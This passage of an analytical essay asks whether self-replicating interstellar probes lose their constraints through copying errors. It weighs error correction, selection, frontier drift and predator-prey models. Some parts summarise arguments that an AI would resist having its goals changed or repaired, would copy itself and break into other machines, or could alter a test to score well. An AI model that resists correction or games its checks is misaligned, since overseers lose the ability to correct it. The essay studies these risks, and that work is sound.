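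But pointers make many other goals short too. The probe must also have routines for mining, flying and sending reports, and an order to run any of them forever would take about 48 bits too. Before selection, a probe reduced to one short order is therefore no more likely to copy itself forever than to mine or send reports forever.

An aim to have as many copies as possible also needs a test of what counts as a copy. The makers would have to decide whether to count a probe with a damaged memory, a cheaper engine, or a distant relative as its builder. The scoring formula uses the term "working copy" without settling these cases. The probe may already have an inspection routine that compares each finished machine with the blueprint, in which case the goal would need only a pointer to that routine.

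Damage to that test changes the goal. If the routine no longer checked that the engine runs, the probe would earn five points for a hull that could never leave, and hulls are quicker to build than working probes. A probe trying to maximise its points would build whatever was easiest to build that still passed the test. So a machine could have copying as its only aim and still fill a star system with things that can't copy themselves.

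### Wanting to copy and merely copying

A probe that only ran its factory program couldn't go wrong in that way, because it wouldn't be trying to score points. The term "bare replicator" covers both a machine that wants to copy itself and one that merely does so. A machine that wants to copy itself compares plans by how many copies each would lead to. If it runs out of metal, it looks for another way to get some, perhaps by dismantling its neighbour. A machine that merely copies follows steps that happen to end in a copy, as a bacterium does when it divides, and if a step fails it has no reason to look for an alternative.

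*Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* gives an example of a machine that does well on a measure without having a high score as its goal. A program that learns to sort examples into classes could reach 100 per cent accuracy by altering the test so that only one class appeared. The post, by a machine-learning researcher, reports that typical programs of this kind don't seem to do so even when they have the chance. Training has made them accurate without making them seek accuracy by every available means.

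A machine that copies itself without having copying as a goal can still be dangerous. The same post describes an imagined AI resembling "grey goo", the hypothetical swarm of tiny machines that consumes everything to make more of itself. The AI has no model of the world and can't plan, but its behaviour fits conditions on Earth so well that it might wipe people out. A probe like this would be easier to stop than one that wants to copy, because it wouldn't foresee an attack or work around a blockade, but a galaxy might contain nobody to stop it.

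Damage to the scoring formula can produce either a probe that aims to make copies or a bare replicator, which copies without any motive. If only the third line survives, the planning software remains intact and the probe aims to make copies. If all four lines disappear, every plan scores zero, and the outcome depends on how the software breaks ties. Suppose it takes the first plan on its list, and that plan is to build a copy. The probe and its copies are then bare replicators, even though the deletion removed the aim of copying.

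### Does anything push goals toward simplicity?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has described an argument that an AI's goals will become simpler as its intelligence grows. He offered it as a reconstruction of Yudkowsky's ideas and didn't claim to endorse it. According to the argument, intelligence involves finding patterns, which let a mind store what it knows in compressed form. If this pressure toward compression also acts on goals, they will become simpler too. The simplest goals have few limits on where they apply, and a mind can evaluate them piece by piece and add up the results. For example, making as many small objects as possible everywhere is a simpler goal than making as many as possible in one room, because it doesn't need a definition of "room".

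The goal "as many copies as possible" has the same form, and dropping a cap does make the goal shorter. But copying is only one of many goals of that form, and Ngo's argument ends with an AI filling the universe with tiny, meaningless shapes.

One commenter objected that compression shortens a mind's representation of a goal without changing the goal itself. Suppose an AI has to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers up to ten. Once it learns the idea of evenness, it can store the task more briefly as "pick an even number", but it will accept the same answers. Ngo answered that some goals can't survive a change of ideas. Someone who wanted to reach the edge of a flat Earth, and then learned that the Earth is round, would have to replace the goal with one that made sense, such as going to the poles or into space. Another commenter said that a dog seems to have more complex goals than a single-celled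 animal, and a person more complex goals than a dog, which is the opposite of what Ngo's argument implies.

The argument could apply only to how an intelligent probe interprets a damaged order, because random damage is not compression. A single flipped bit can turn "spare inhabited worlds" into "spase inhabited worlds". A simple program would not recognize the verb and would ignore the order, but a machine that looked for the simplest sensible reading would probably treat "spase" as a misspelling, and its preference for simplicity would then repair the goal. If half the sentence were missing, the simplest reading might be something the makers never meant.

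Ngo also suggests that an AI would resist changes to its goals, because a change would make its current goals harder to achieve. This resistance would protect an intact probe's goals from drifting, but a probe whose goals were already damaged would also resist having them repaired.

The opposite view, that nothing systematically pushes goals in one direction, appears in the comments under *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*. One commenter imagined possible goals as a flat plain with dangerous patches scattered over it. A machine starting in a safe place may wander into a dangerous patch, but nothing pulls it there. He asked whether learning, self-reprogramming or "bit-flips from cosmic rays" would make goals drift in a particular direction. He saw no reason to expect this, apart from a pull toward goals that can be implemented in many ways. A reply added that evolution would favour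 machines whose flipped bits happened to help them spread, without pushing any single machine in that direction.

The commenter later extended his list to six exceptions:

- An agent with conflicting goals may end up following whichever goal wins.
- An agent may delete a preference that defeats itself.
- Machines that reproduce may evolve toward goals that help them reproduce.
- Random change may favour goals with many possible implementations.
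- An AI that writes its successors may favour goals that are easy to program and check.
- Human programmers can shut the system down and edit it.

The human programmers can do little about a probe many light years from home. The self-defeating preference matters more, because it gives a machine a reason to remove a constraint on purpose. The thread's example was a paperclip-maker that strongly disliked one meaningless string of characters. Anyone who learned of the dislike could threaten to print the string, so the paperclip-maker would do better to build a successor without the dislike. A probe whose enemies could exploit its concern for inhabited worlds might reason the same way if making copies were its overriding aim.

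Counting possible memories shows how strongly random damage favors goals with many implementations. Suppose that damage has made every bit of a specification random, and that the software reads an order from the first k bits and ignores the rest. A particular order then has probability 2^-k. An order one bit shorter is twice as likely, so a 48-bit order is about a million times as common as a 68-bit one. This tendency toward simple goals requires neither selection nor intelligence.

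The pull is weak in absolute terms, though. Only one random specification in 280 trillion would contain a particular 48-bit order, and an equally short order to mine or to report home would be just as common. Once randomized, orders written in words would nearly all be nonsense. A scoring formula stored as four numbers would still define a goal, but by symmetry it would have about a 50% chance of rewarding each copy beyond the second and about a 50% chance of rewarding harm to inhabited worlds. Neither format makes copying the usual result, and a galactic expansion would be over long before any specification became random.

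## Where the tendency to copy is stored

Premise (3) is that the ability and the tendency to copy outlast the machine's other aims. Deletion by itself doesn't favour them, so the premise holds only if something in the machine's design does. In lectures from 1949, published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann showed where such an advantage could come from.

Von Neumann's machine floats among loose parts. A constructor, A, builds whatever a coded description specifies. A copier, B, duplicates descriptions without interpreting them. A control unit, C, switches on A and B in the right order, attaches a copy of the description to the new machine and releases it. The machine may also build another device, D, which plays no part in copying. The machine carries a description of all four.

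Von Neumann then asked what a random change to one element would do. If the change is in A, B or C, the machine usually fails to copy itself completely, for example because C no longer starts the other units at the right time. If it is in the description of A, B or C, the offspring is sterile. But if it is in the description of D, the offspring copies itself as well as before and builds an altered D, and so do its descendants. He concluded that a random mutation is most probably lethal but may be inherited.

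A probe's telescopes and its orders about inhabited worlds belong to D. Selection removes damage to the copying units, so the damage that builds up over the generations is mainly to D.

Offspring do not inherit a fault in the working D, as opposed to its description, because A builds them from the description. The cosmic ray that erased the cap in the opening example did lasting harm only because the factory copied the memory that the probe was using. If the factory had copied a sealed master description instead, the same hit would have removed the cap from that probe but not from its offspring.

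The cap on copying fits neither of von Neumann's rules. It governs copying, so it belongs with the control unit, yet a probe that loses it copies as well as before. Von Neumann's own machine has a limit of this kind. B consumes the description it reads and makes two copies. A uses up one while building the offspring, and the other goes to the offspring, so the parent has no description left and cannot copy itself again. A line of such machines never has more than one fertile member. The book's editor, Arthur Burks, points out that if B made three copies, the parent and the offspring would each end up with one. An error in the description of B that made it produce three copies instead of two could then start a line that doubles every generation, although under the general rule a change there should leave the offspring sterile.

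A constructor has no special tendency to build itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains that a constructor can follow instructions to build machines unlike itself, which may or may not be able to copy themselves, and can give them the instructions it used. A probe's factory could therefore survive every error and still build only telescopes. Premise (3) also requires that whatever makes the factory start copying the whole probe survives, and designers could put that trigger in several places.

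### Three designs under the same damage

Suppose a probe's copying machinery takes up 10 million bits, its aims 99,000 and its constraints 1,000. Every bit matters, and copying gets one bit in a billion wrong. About one copy in 100 then has broken copying machinery, one in 10,000 has lost its aims, and one in a million has lost its constraints. What happens to those copies depends on how the makers connected copying to everything else.

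The simplest probe runs a fixed copying routine whenever it reaches a star, and its constraints are separate checks that can halt the routine. For every copy that loses its constraints, 10,000 have broken copying machinery. But only the unconstrained copy can reproduce, so its descendants also lack constraints. If later errors also erase the descendants' aims, they do nothing but copy themselves.

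A planning probe has no such routine. Its makers give it an aim, such as that it and its descendants survey as many star systems as possible, and its planning software works out that building copies serves that aim. In *AGI-08 Talk*, computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) argued that a sufficiently powerful robot built only to play chess would try to break into other machines and copy itself for a similar reason.

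If damage erases the planning probe's aim, the probe stops copying, unless its software breaks ties in favour of copying. If damage changes the aim from surveying systems to mining asteroids, the probe goes on copying, because more probes mine more asteroids. If damage removes only the cap on copies, the probe builds as many as its aim can use, and they all survey. The probe copies only while it has some aim that copies would serve. This design could therefore produce the machines with changed motives that Benford warned about, but it would rarely produce a machine with only the drive to copy.

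A probe that copies itself as a result of planning may not keep planning. If its software reaches the same conclusion at every star, it could save the copying plan and reuse it without working it out again. The saved plan is a fixed routine, so it can keep running after damage has erased the aim that justified it.

The makers could also tie the constraints so closely to the copying machinery that neither works without the other. For instance, they could encrypt the blueprint and use the value specification as the key. Changing a single bit of the specification would give the wrong key, so the blueprint would decode to nonsense and the factory could build nothing. About one copy in 100 would still fail, as in the other designs, but a copy with a damaged specification could not make further copies.

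A simpler design would have the software check the specification against a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and refuse to copy if the two don't match. This gives less protection, because an error that disabled the check would leave a probe that copies itself no matter what its specification contains. The encrypted version has no single step that an error could disable in this way. It is most vulnerable during construction, when the factory holds the decoded blueprint. Breaking the link would then take two errors, one that saved the decoded blueprint for the offspring and another that made the offspring skip the decoding.

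| Damage | Fixed routine | Planner | Encrypted blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints erased | Copies without limit and keeps its aims | Copies as long as copies serve its aim | Stops copying |
| Aims erased | Copies within its limits | Usually stops copying | Stops copying |
| Aims and constraints erased | Becomes a bare replicator | Usually stops copying | Stops copying |
| Aims changed | Copies and pursues the new aim | Copies if copies serve the new aim | Stops copying |
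| Copying machinery broken | Line ends | Line ends | Line ends |

### A limit that copying uses up

A self-replicating machine copies by default unless its makers design it otherwise. In his paper on curbing such machines, Ellery mentions a theory that proliferation is the natural state of all cells. He writes that copying is the default for cells because they evolved that way, and that it would not be the default for a machine. But a probe with a fixed copying routine and a separate cap does copy by default, as a cell does, because the cap is an order to stop, and deleting that order leaves the copying switched on. If each round of copying instead used up a permit, deleting permits would reduce the copying.

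Ellery's counter works like a supply of permits. He modelled it on telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, which in most human tissues lose 50 to 200 DNA letters each time a cell divides. After about 50 divisions, they are too short for the cell to divide again.

His machine stores each bit in a small magnetic ring. This kind of memory flew on the Apollo spacecraft and is much less prone to radiation errors than solid-state electronics. A tail of blank memory cells leads into the stored instructions. Before copying itself, the machine physically removes one cell from this tail. A separate counter controls how many offspring it builds. For each one, the machine assembles a blank memory with an equally shortened tail and copies the instructions into it. The parent and its descendants can no longer copy themselves once their tails run out.

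If each machine makes two offspring per generation and stays fertile, the population triples every generation, so a tail of 13 cells allows about 1.6 million machines. Ellery gives 424 billion machines after 24 generations for the galaxy, but that total counts the surviving parents again in every generation. Tripling 24 times gives 282 billion.

He considers physically removing cells a more robust limit than a number in memory. A flipped bit can turn a stored limit of two into 66, but it can't put back a missing cell. Deletion, the kind of damage that most clearly supports premise (2), would only make the line of copies end sooner.

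Ellery identifies a weakness in the second counter. If each machine built only one offspring per generation, the tail alone would be enough, but reaching 1.5 million machines would take 20 or 21 generations instead of 13. Building two offspring with identical tails requires an extra loop, such as a toggle switch, and if that loop malfunctioned, the parent could keep building without limit. Ellery calls this "exactly analogous" to cancer, in which most tumours switch on an enzyme that rebuilds their telomeres.

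A stuck switch is only loosely analogous to the enzyme, because it does not lengthen the tail. If only the parent's switch is faulty, its offspring have working switches, since the factory built them from an intact blueprint. If the fault is in the blueprint and every machine builds three offspring instead of two, 13 generations produce 67 million machines instead of 1.6 million, but the tails still run out. A fault in how the factory makes tails would resemble the enzyme more closely. The factory needs an instruction for the length of each offspring's tail. An error that replaced "as long as mine" with "thirteen cells" would give every generation a full tail, and the line would never end.

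As a last safeguard, Ellery proposes a computer virus that stays dormant in memory until the parent starts building a third offspring. The virus would then overwrite the connection strengths of the neural networks that control the machine. Setting them all to zero would cut every connection, but metal sometimes grows fine whiskers that could bridge the gaps. He therefore suggests values that make each network output its own connection strengths, which would make it useless for any other task.

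Like other constraints, the virus can be damaged without impairing the probe's ability to copy itself, so errors in the virus can accumulate for generations before anything triggers it. If the switch fails because it no longer registers a third offspring, any virus trigger that relies on the same count will also fail.

An error in a machine's memory cannot remove a limit that lies outside the machine. Ellery and Eiben propose limiting self-copying machines on the Moon by controlling their supply of salt. The machines would need sodium and chlorine to make magnets, glass and silicone, and both elements are scarce on the Moon. People on Earth could therefore end the copying by stopping salt shipments, however the machines' instructions had changed. In a later paper, Ellery takes up two approaches from the earlier one, cutting off supplies and correcting errors, and considers only error correction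 applicable to an interstellar probe.

### Voting and nested codes

The most direct way to correct errors is to store several copies of the same text and take a vote on each bit. Ellery and Eiben note that a bacterium known for surviving radiation carries four to ten copies of its genome, and that the Space Shuttle likewise had five computers. They suggest giving a machine five copies of its genes, and cite a limit on generations as one function that needs this protection.

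With three copies and one error per billion bits, a vote on any given bit goes wrong only if two copies have an error there, and the chance of that is about three in 10^18. Voting would also recover the order to spare inhabited worlds in the probe whose ten backups of it are all unreadable, because at every damaged bit the other nine backups are correct.

Ellery and Eiben call repetition highly inefficient and prefer codes that add check bits. The Hamming code, a simple example, adds three check bits to every four bits of data. Each check bit records whether a different group of data bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. If one of the seven bits flips, the pattern of failed checks identifies it, and the machine can flip it back. Reed-Solomon codes treat several bits as one symbol, so they can handle a burst of damage to neighbouring bits. The version Ellery and Eiben describe for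 spacecraft adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data and can repair any 16 wrong symbols in a block.

Spacecraft combine this code with another that doubles the length of the message. The encoded message takes up about 2.3 times the space of the original, compared with three times for storing three copies and taking a vote among them. Engineers can nest further codes to reach any error rate they choose, if they use more memory. Ellery and Eiben cite a result that the resources required grow only linearly as the error rate falls exponentially.

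At the target error rate of 10^-15 per bit, building 282 billion probes would introduce about 28 errors in total into the copies of a 100,000-bit specification. If further codes cut the rate by another factor of a thousand, probes would probably fill the whole galaxy without one such error.

The makers would need good error correction even if they cared nothing about the probes' values, because the blueprint has to be copied accurately. If each probe builds two copies and then shuts down, the line dies out once more than half the copies fail. Biologists call this kind of limit an error threshold. For a blueprint of a trillion bits, all of which matter, the threshold is about 0.7 errors per trillion bits copied. At that rate, a 100,000-bit specification of the probes' values suffers an error only once in 14 million copyings. If the makers keep the specification and the blueprint in the same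 protected memory, a line that lasts must copy its values at least that accurately. A line could survive a higher error rate if many of the blueprint's bits didn't matter, but its values would then be less safe.

Codes protect only the version of a text that the machine stored. If a faulty planner rewrites its own orders, the memory preserves the new version as faithfully as it did the old one. Voting among copies also fails if one accident, such as a fire in the memory unit, damages most of them at once.

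Ellery and Eiben's proposal to make every remaining mutation disable the machine fits well with error correction, because many codes can detect more errors than they can repair. A probe could fix small errors and then fail to copy itself if any damage remained. They note that self-copying computer programs can already be so brittle that every possible mutation stops them copying.

Even so, they doubt that anyone could fully control how such machines learn and evolve, and they consider partial control more dangerous than none because it gives an illusion of control. This is a fair warning against complacency, but it is hard to reconcile with their own error rates. At one error per billion bits, filling the galaxy would damage the specification about 28 million times instead of 28. Reducing accidents by a factor of a million is a real gain, even if the control is incomplete.

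### Checking the checker

A probe that can reason about its own aims could do some of this checking on purpose. Omohundro (2008) argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions, the formulas they use to score outcomes, from modification. In his talk, he describes a book-loving agent that "some mutation" gives the goal of burning books. An agent that foresees that such a change would make it work against its original goals, like the probe that cares about inhabited worlds, has a reason to check those goals against a backup. The planning design could benefit from this, but a probe that only runs a fixed routine has no such reason to check.

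The reason also depends on how the agent judges the future. If it scores a change to its goal by the goal it has now, the change usually looks bad. If it scores each future by the goal it would have by then, it can do best by switching to a goal that is trivial to achieve.

Omohundro describes exceptions in which even an agent of the first kind would give up part of its goal. If its utility function takes up a lot of storage, the agent may delete parts that it doesn't expect to use. He thinks this is unlikely, but it would cause the loss of detail that premise (2) predicts. For example, a probe short of memory in a region with no inhabited worlds might delete its order to spare such worlds, and its descendants might later reach one. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that a defeated system will accept changes that preserve some of its goals if the alternative is destruction.

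The checking mechanism can also break. Von Neumann raised this problem in the discussion after his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. One can always build a second machine that monitors the first and corrects its errors, but then nothing checks the second machine. The pair will also make more errors than the first machine alone, because it has more parts.

He suggested connecting three machines that compare results after every step. They accept any result that at least two of them produce and stop if all three differ. A machine that makes one error in 10 billion steps will make about 100 errors in a problem of a trillion steps. Three such machines connected this way have only about one chance in 33 million of failing on the same problem.

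A probe whose checker raises false alarms and blocks copying leaves no further descendants. If the checker instead never raises an alarm, the fault has no effect at first, and the offspring inherit it. The worst fault is damage to the spare copy that the checker uses as its reference, because the checker would then overwrite sound orders with damaged ones in that probe and all its descendants.

Suppose a checker of 10,000 bits protects the 1,000 bits of constraints and repairs every error in them for as long as it works. At one error per billion bits, a line of probes has a one in 100,000 chance of losing the checker at each copying. Only after that can it lose the constraints, with a chance of one in a million at each copying. Many tumours likewise need more than one mutation to start. Ignoring selection, about three lines in a billion lose both the checker and the constraints within 24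 generations, whereas 24 in a million lose the constraints if there is no checker. After 20,000 generations, about 0.2 per cent of lines with a checker have lost the constraints, compared with 2 per cent of those without. The checker's benefit falls from more than 8,000-fold to about tenfold because nearly a fifth of the lines have lost it by then.

An expansion could well last that long. Twenty-four generations are enough to produce hundreds of billions of probes, but spreading them across the galaxy in so few generations requires very long flights. If each probe flies only to a neighbouring star five light years away, crossing the galaxy's 100,000 light years takes 20,000 generations.

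### When the hardware fails first

In Kowald's *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, manufacturing errors destroy a probe's ability to copy itself "without a single bit being changed" in its computers. The probe keeps its orders but can no longer copy itself, which is the opposite of a bare replicator.

No machine cuts, welds or weighs with perfect accuracy. Its small errors carry over into the tools that build the next generation, making that generation slightly less accurate. Kowald compares this with ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins and are partly made of proteins themselves. If ribosomes are too inaccurate, each generation is worse than the last until production collapses. Above a critical level of accuracy, the error rate stabilizes, and living cells normally stay above that level.

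In his model, each generation of probes works 95 per cent as well as the one before, so generation n works 0.95^n times as well as the original. Copying stops when this figure falls below 10 per cent, which happens after 45 generations, or 225 light years from home. Building a copy takes about 500 years at first and longer as quality declines. The probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years but need 114,000 years for the next 100. Without errors, they would reach 225 light years in 45,000 years.

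The 5 per cent loss is illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it. With a loss of 0.1 per cent per generation, copying would continue for about 2,300 generations, across 11,500 light years. With a loss of 0.01 per cent, it would continue across 115,000 light years, more than the width of the galaxy. The model also includes no recovery, so any steady loss eventually ends in collapse.

Kowald concedes that engineers could build a probe that avoids this collapse, so his case depends on the economic argument that the makers would not pay for one. He argues that more distant stars pose less of a military threat, and that visiting them adds less to what the makers have already learned. Even without errors, probes would need 40,000 years to reach stars 200 light years away. Long-lived animals reach 100 to 200 years, and he estimates that a species that had abolished ageing would still live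 only about 1,000 years on average because of accidents and disease.

High accuracy slows copying because the factory rejects more parts and needs more checks and better machines, so makers in a hurry have a reason to avoid it. Very low accuracy also slows copying, because badly made equipment works inefficiently. Kowald concludes that the fastest design lies between these extremes, below the accuracy needed to copy indefinitely.

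The obvious reply is quality control. The blueprint is digital and need not wear out, so a probe can measure each new part against the blueprint instead of its own worn parts. Machinists have long used rough tools to make more accurate ones, but the model does not allow for this. Kowald's economic argument also has to hold for every civilisation, since a single civilisation that wanted lasting probes could fill the galaxy.

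If he is right about the makers' priorities, they would probably neglect protection of the value specification too. But the hardware could fail before many probes had lost their constraints. At the earlier rate of one loss per million copyings, only 45 probes in a million would lack constraints by the time copying stopped. Those probes would also inherit worn factories, and losing a cap would not make a factory more accurate. However, Kowald's formula gives every probe in a generation the same quality. Real factories would make some copies better than others, and the better ones could keep copying after the rest had stopped.

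## How selection sorts the damaged machines

As in von Neumann's machine, selection removes faults in a probe's copying machinery. Even if errors strike every part of the memory equally often, the probes still flying will mostly carry damage that doesn't stop them from copying.

### Damage in the survivors

Suppose a probe's copying machinery takes up 100 million bits and its constraints take up 100,000. Copying gets one bit in a billion wrong, and an error in any bit causes a fault. About 9.5 per cent of copies then have a fault in the machinery, and one in 10,000 has a fault in the constraints. If each probe builds two copies and shuts down, an average of about 1.81 of them can copy themselves. The population therefore grows despite the faults, as long as there are free stars.

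A working probe in generation 10,000 is the result of 10,000 successive copyings. On average, that many copyings would produce about 1,000 machinery errors, but this probe's ancestors had none, because a single one would have ended the line. The same copyings would produce one constraint error on average, and nothing removes it. The chance of avoiding such an error for 10,000 generations is about 37 per cent, so about 63 per cent of the surviving lines have lost their constraints, although the loss gave them no advantage.

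The constraints fail no faster than they would if the machinery never failed, and the figure would still be 63 per cent. But an engineer who examined the survivors would find all the damage in a thousandth of the memory, and might wrongly conclude that something was attacking the constraints. Every survivor can still copy itself, so this filter supports premise (3) even if mutants don't spread at the expense of the rest.

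Encrypting the blueprint with the value specification as the key would change that result. Only about nine more copies in every 100,000 would fail, and every surviving probe would have its constraints intact.

### How much machinery a line can keep intact

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how long a self-copying molecule could be before copying errors destroyed the information in it. A similar calculation works for probes. Suppose each probe makes two copies, its machinery takes L bits, and each bit is miscopied with probability u. The average number of working copies is then 2(1−u)^L, which must exceed 1 for the line to last, so L must be less than about (ln 2)/u, or 0.69/u. At one error per billion bits, the limit is about 690 million bits. A probe with a billion bits of machinery would leave only 0.74 working copies on average, and its line would usually die out long before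 it lost its constraints.

*Lethal mutagenesis and evolutionary epidemiology*, which deals with driving viruses extinct by raising their mutation rate, gives a more general formula. When lethal mutations do most of the harm, the highest error rate a population can survive is its growth rate divided by the fraction of errors that are lethal. A population of probes that doubles every generation has a growth rate of 0.69, so it can survive 0.69 errors per copy if every error is lethal. If only one error in ten stopped a probe from copying, the population could survive 6.9 errors per copy, and the machinery could be ten times as long. The surviving probes would still carry the harmless errors.

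A line below the limit can also die out by chance. In *Mutation Induced Extinction in Finite Populations*, Wylie and Shakhnovich (2012) calculated the average time to extinction in a model where every mutation is either lethal or neutral, as in the example above. They explain that a small population can die out sooner because it is more subject to chance and less to selection. An expansion that begins with one probe has the smallest possible starting population. With 100 million bits of machinery, that probe's line has about a 1 per cent chance of dying out. With 600 million bits, still below the limit, the chance is about two in three.

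These figures assume that a probe shuts down after building its copies. *Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox of the Origin* contrasts bacteria, in which two daughters replace the mother, with a self-copying RNA molecule that survives copying. The extinction limit applies only to the bacteria. A probe that never wore out could likewise keep building copies until one worked. If it wore out after ten copies, the limit would be ln 10/u, or 2.3 billion bits. Five times as many copies would allow only about three times as much machinery.

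Eigen's own threshold is the right one for the constraints because it concerns competition between intact and damaged types. If probes with intact constraints leave σ times as many copies as probes without them, selection can preserve at most ln σ/u bits of constraints. If losing the constraints doesn't affect copying, σ is 1 and ln σ is zero, so selection can't preserve any bits. Preserving all 100,000 bits would require probes with intact constraints to leave at least 1.0001 times as many copies as the others.

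Lethal faults elsewhere in the memory don't change this. *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* finds that a threshold remains when some mutants cannot copy themselves, and that it disappears only if the share of lethal mutants is very high. A probe that has lost only its constraints can still compete with intact probes because its ability to copy itself is undamaged.

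### Constraints that slow copying and constraints that help it

Whether selection preserves a constraint therefore depends on how losing it affects the number of working copies. A cap of two copies limits copying wherever a star has material for three, and an order to study each system for a century before launching anything delays it, so selection favors probes that lose either constraint. An order never to return to the home system doesn't affect copying by a probe 10,000 light years away, so selection neither preserves nor removes it. Selection does preserve an order to scrap any copy that fails inspection, because a probe without it would waste fuel launching copies that don't work.

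The table shows the share of working probes that have lost a constraint, assuming errors break that constraint in one copy in 10,000 and nothing repairs it.

| Effect of losing the constraint | Share without it after 100 generations | Share without it after 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent more copies | 93 per cent | Nearly all |
| No effect on copying | 1 per cent | 63 per cent |
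| 1 per cent fewer copies | 0.6 per cent | 1 per cent |

When losing the constraint reduces copying, the share of probes without it levels off once selection removes them as fast as errors produce them. That share equals the rate at which errors break the constraint divided by the fraction by which its loss reduces copying. Here that is 1 in 10,000 divided by 1 in 100, or 1 per cent. Nearly every probe keeps the constraint, but in a fleet of 282 billion, 2.8 billion lack it. If a single unconstrained probe could do serious harm, selection would be a poor substitute for error correction.

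A constraint's effect also depends on how much material a star has and whether its inhabitants can shoot, so an order could survive in one region and be lost in another during the same expansion.

Selection sorts aims the same way it sorts constraints. Surveying a star system takes time and power that a probe could use for copying, so a probe that loses the order to survey may copy a little faster. If the survey also locates the best ore, losing the order makes the probe worse at copying. Step (5), the drift toward bare copying, requires every other aim to be neutral or to hinder copying, and it is easy to think of aims that help it.

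### How fast mutants take over

If mutants leave 10 per cent more copies than other probes, the ratio of mutants to others grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. Going from 1 in 10,000 to equal numbers takes ln 10,000/ln 1.1, or about 97 generations. This figure counts only the descendants of the first mutants. If errors turn one copy in 10,000 into a new mutant every generation, a population that begins with no mutants reaches equal numbers in about 73 generations.

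The time mutants take to draw level depends much more on the size of their advantage than on their starting number. A single mutant among 282 billion probes would need about 277 generations, less than three times as long as a group with the same advantage that began at 1 in 10,000. Starting from 1 in 10,000, mutants with a 50 per cent advantage draw level in about 23 generations, those with a 1 per cent advantage in 926, and those with a 0.1 per cent advantage in about 9,200.

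If the expansion filled the galaxy in 24 generations, a 10 per cent advantage would bring the mutants to only about 0.9 per cent of the population. If the probes hopped five light years at a time, 97 generations would take them 485 light years, less than half a per cent of the way across the galaxy. In that case, mutants would outnumber the rest for almost the whole expansion. *Space races*, a paper on how fast civilisations could settle the universe, makes the same argument against models with short hops. Long-range settlement involves few generations, so selection has little time to act.

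The takeover formula also assumes that all probes compete for the same stars, but probes on opposite sides of the galaxy never meet. Once every star in a region has a probe, extra copies have nowhere to go, and a mutant that builds three copies has no advantage over a neighbour that builds two.

### Chance and speed at the frontier

Most copying therefore happens at the outer edge of the expansion, where stars are still free. Suppose the edge is a straight line moving outward, and one mutant on it has descendants that spread 10 per cent faster than the others. They advance ahead of the line and sideways along it. By the time the rest of the edge has moved 1,000 light years, the mutants hold a stretch about 920 light years wide. With a 1 per cent advantage, they would hold about 280 light years. The mutants take over a widening wedge of the galaxy, while the stars the original probes have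 already settled stay as they were.

Oskar Hallatschek and David Nelson modelled wedges like this for living populations that spread across a surface. Populations at a frontier are also vulnerable to harmful mutations in a way that large, well-mixed populations are not. The few individuals at the very front become the ancestors of everyone beyond them, and they are there partly by luck, so a harmful mutation that arises among them can travel with the front. Stephan Peischl and Laurent Excoffier have studied how such mutations accumulate, and they call the resulting burden expansion load.

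The effect on probes could be large. Suppose an error in any of one million bits makes a factory 1 per cent less productive without stopping it, and one copy in 1,000 picks up such a fault. In a large, well-mixed population, selection would remove the affected probes fast enough to keep the average loss of output at about 0.1 per cent. But if a single probe settles each new star, and chance alone decides which probe that is, nothing removes the faults. After 20,000 hops, a line carries about 20 of them and its factories have lost about 18 per cent of their output. This is an upper estimate, because a probe from a faster factory would sometimes reach the next star first.

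The same luck can carry a probe forward after it has lost a constraint that helps copying, so the third row of the table is too optimistic for a frontier. It can also end a line that has just lost a constraint that hinders copying, before the advantage has had time to take effect. Selection is therefore less reliable at the frontier than the well-mixed calculations suggest.

### Mutants that prey on other probes

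A mutant could also gain by taking other probes apart. In 2005 Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that damaged probes would attack healthy ones and limit their numbers, which might explain why we have seen none. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the healthy probes would survive.

Wiley's mainly geographic objection, in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, is that one probe could hardly chase down another between the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. Animals get caught because they rest, eat and don't spend their lives running in a straight line from where their ancestors began, whereas probes head outward at full speed. A predator also has to stop to copy itself, so it gains no ground when its prey stops to do the same. Predators that arise on one side of the home star can't catch the probes flying away on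 the other side before those probes reach the edge of the galaxy.

Even so, predators could keep healthy probes from reaching the region beyond them, which Wiley calls a shadow. Enough separate outbreaks around the home star could completely surround the healthy probes. Wiley doubts that outbreaks would be so common, because engineers could prevent a mutated copy from ever working, perhaps with a simple checksum. Even if they could not, part of the galaxy would go unvisited by several civilisations only if the shadows of their predators overlapped there.

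In *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, Forgan (2019) modelled the contest with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use for predators and their prey. In these equations, prey multiply on their own, while predators multiply by catching prey and die off without them. Forgan linked 500 stars into a network and let probes travel along the links. One star began with 1,800 prey and 1,000 predators, and the others were empty.

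In most runs the two populations rose and fell in turn before settling, and large numbers of prey survived. For a single star with Forgan's values, the equations balance at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators, far below the 20,000 prey the star could support. When very few probes travelled between stars, the network took 200 to 400 million years to settle. When growth rates or the supply of material differed between stars, the totals kept fluctuating, but the prey still persisted. Forgan concluded that predators would not hide the probes from us.

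The prey survive in this model partly because the predators can eat nothing else. When prey become scarce, the predators starve and the prey recover. In *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, Chen, Ni and Ong instead assume that predators can still mine asteroids like any other probe, and that mutation converts a fixed share of prey into predators. The prey then die out and the mutant predators replace them.

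In the model's main example, the mutants win even though they copy more slowly when left to themselves. In arbitrary units, they grow at 0.75 from asteroids alone, after allowing for deaths, while the originals grow at 0.99 after allowing for mutation. But the mutants keep multiplying however few originals are left, and each mutant destroys some of the originals. Once there are more than about two units of mutants, the originals lose more probes than they build. A mutant can therefore spread "at the expense of the others", in the words of premise (4), without copying faster.

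Their equations leave out distance, so every mutant can reach every original. This assumption is reasonable within one star system, where there might be many probes, but much less so across a galaxy. If Wiley is right about outward flight, it would protect many of the originals, at least until the expansion reached the galaxy's edge and the predators had time to catch up.

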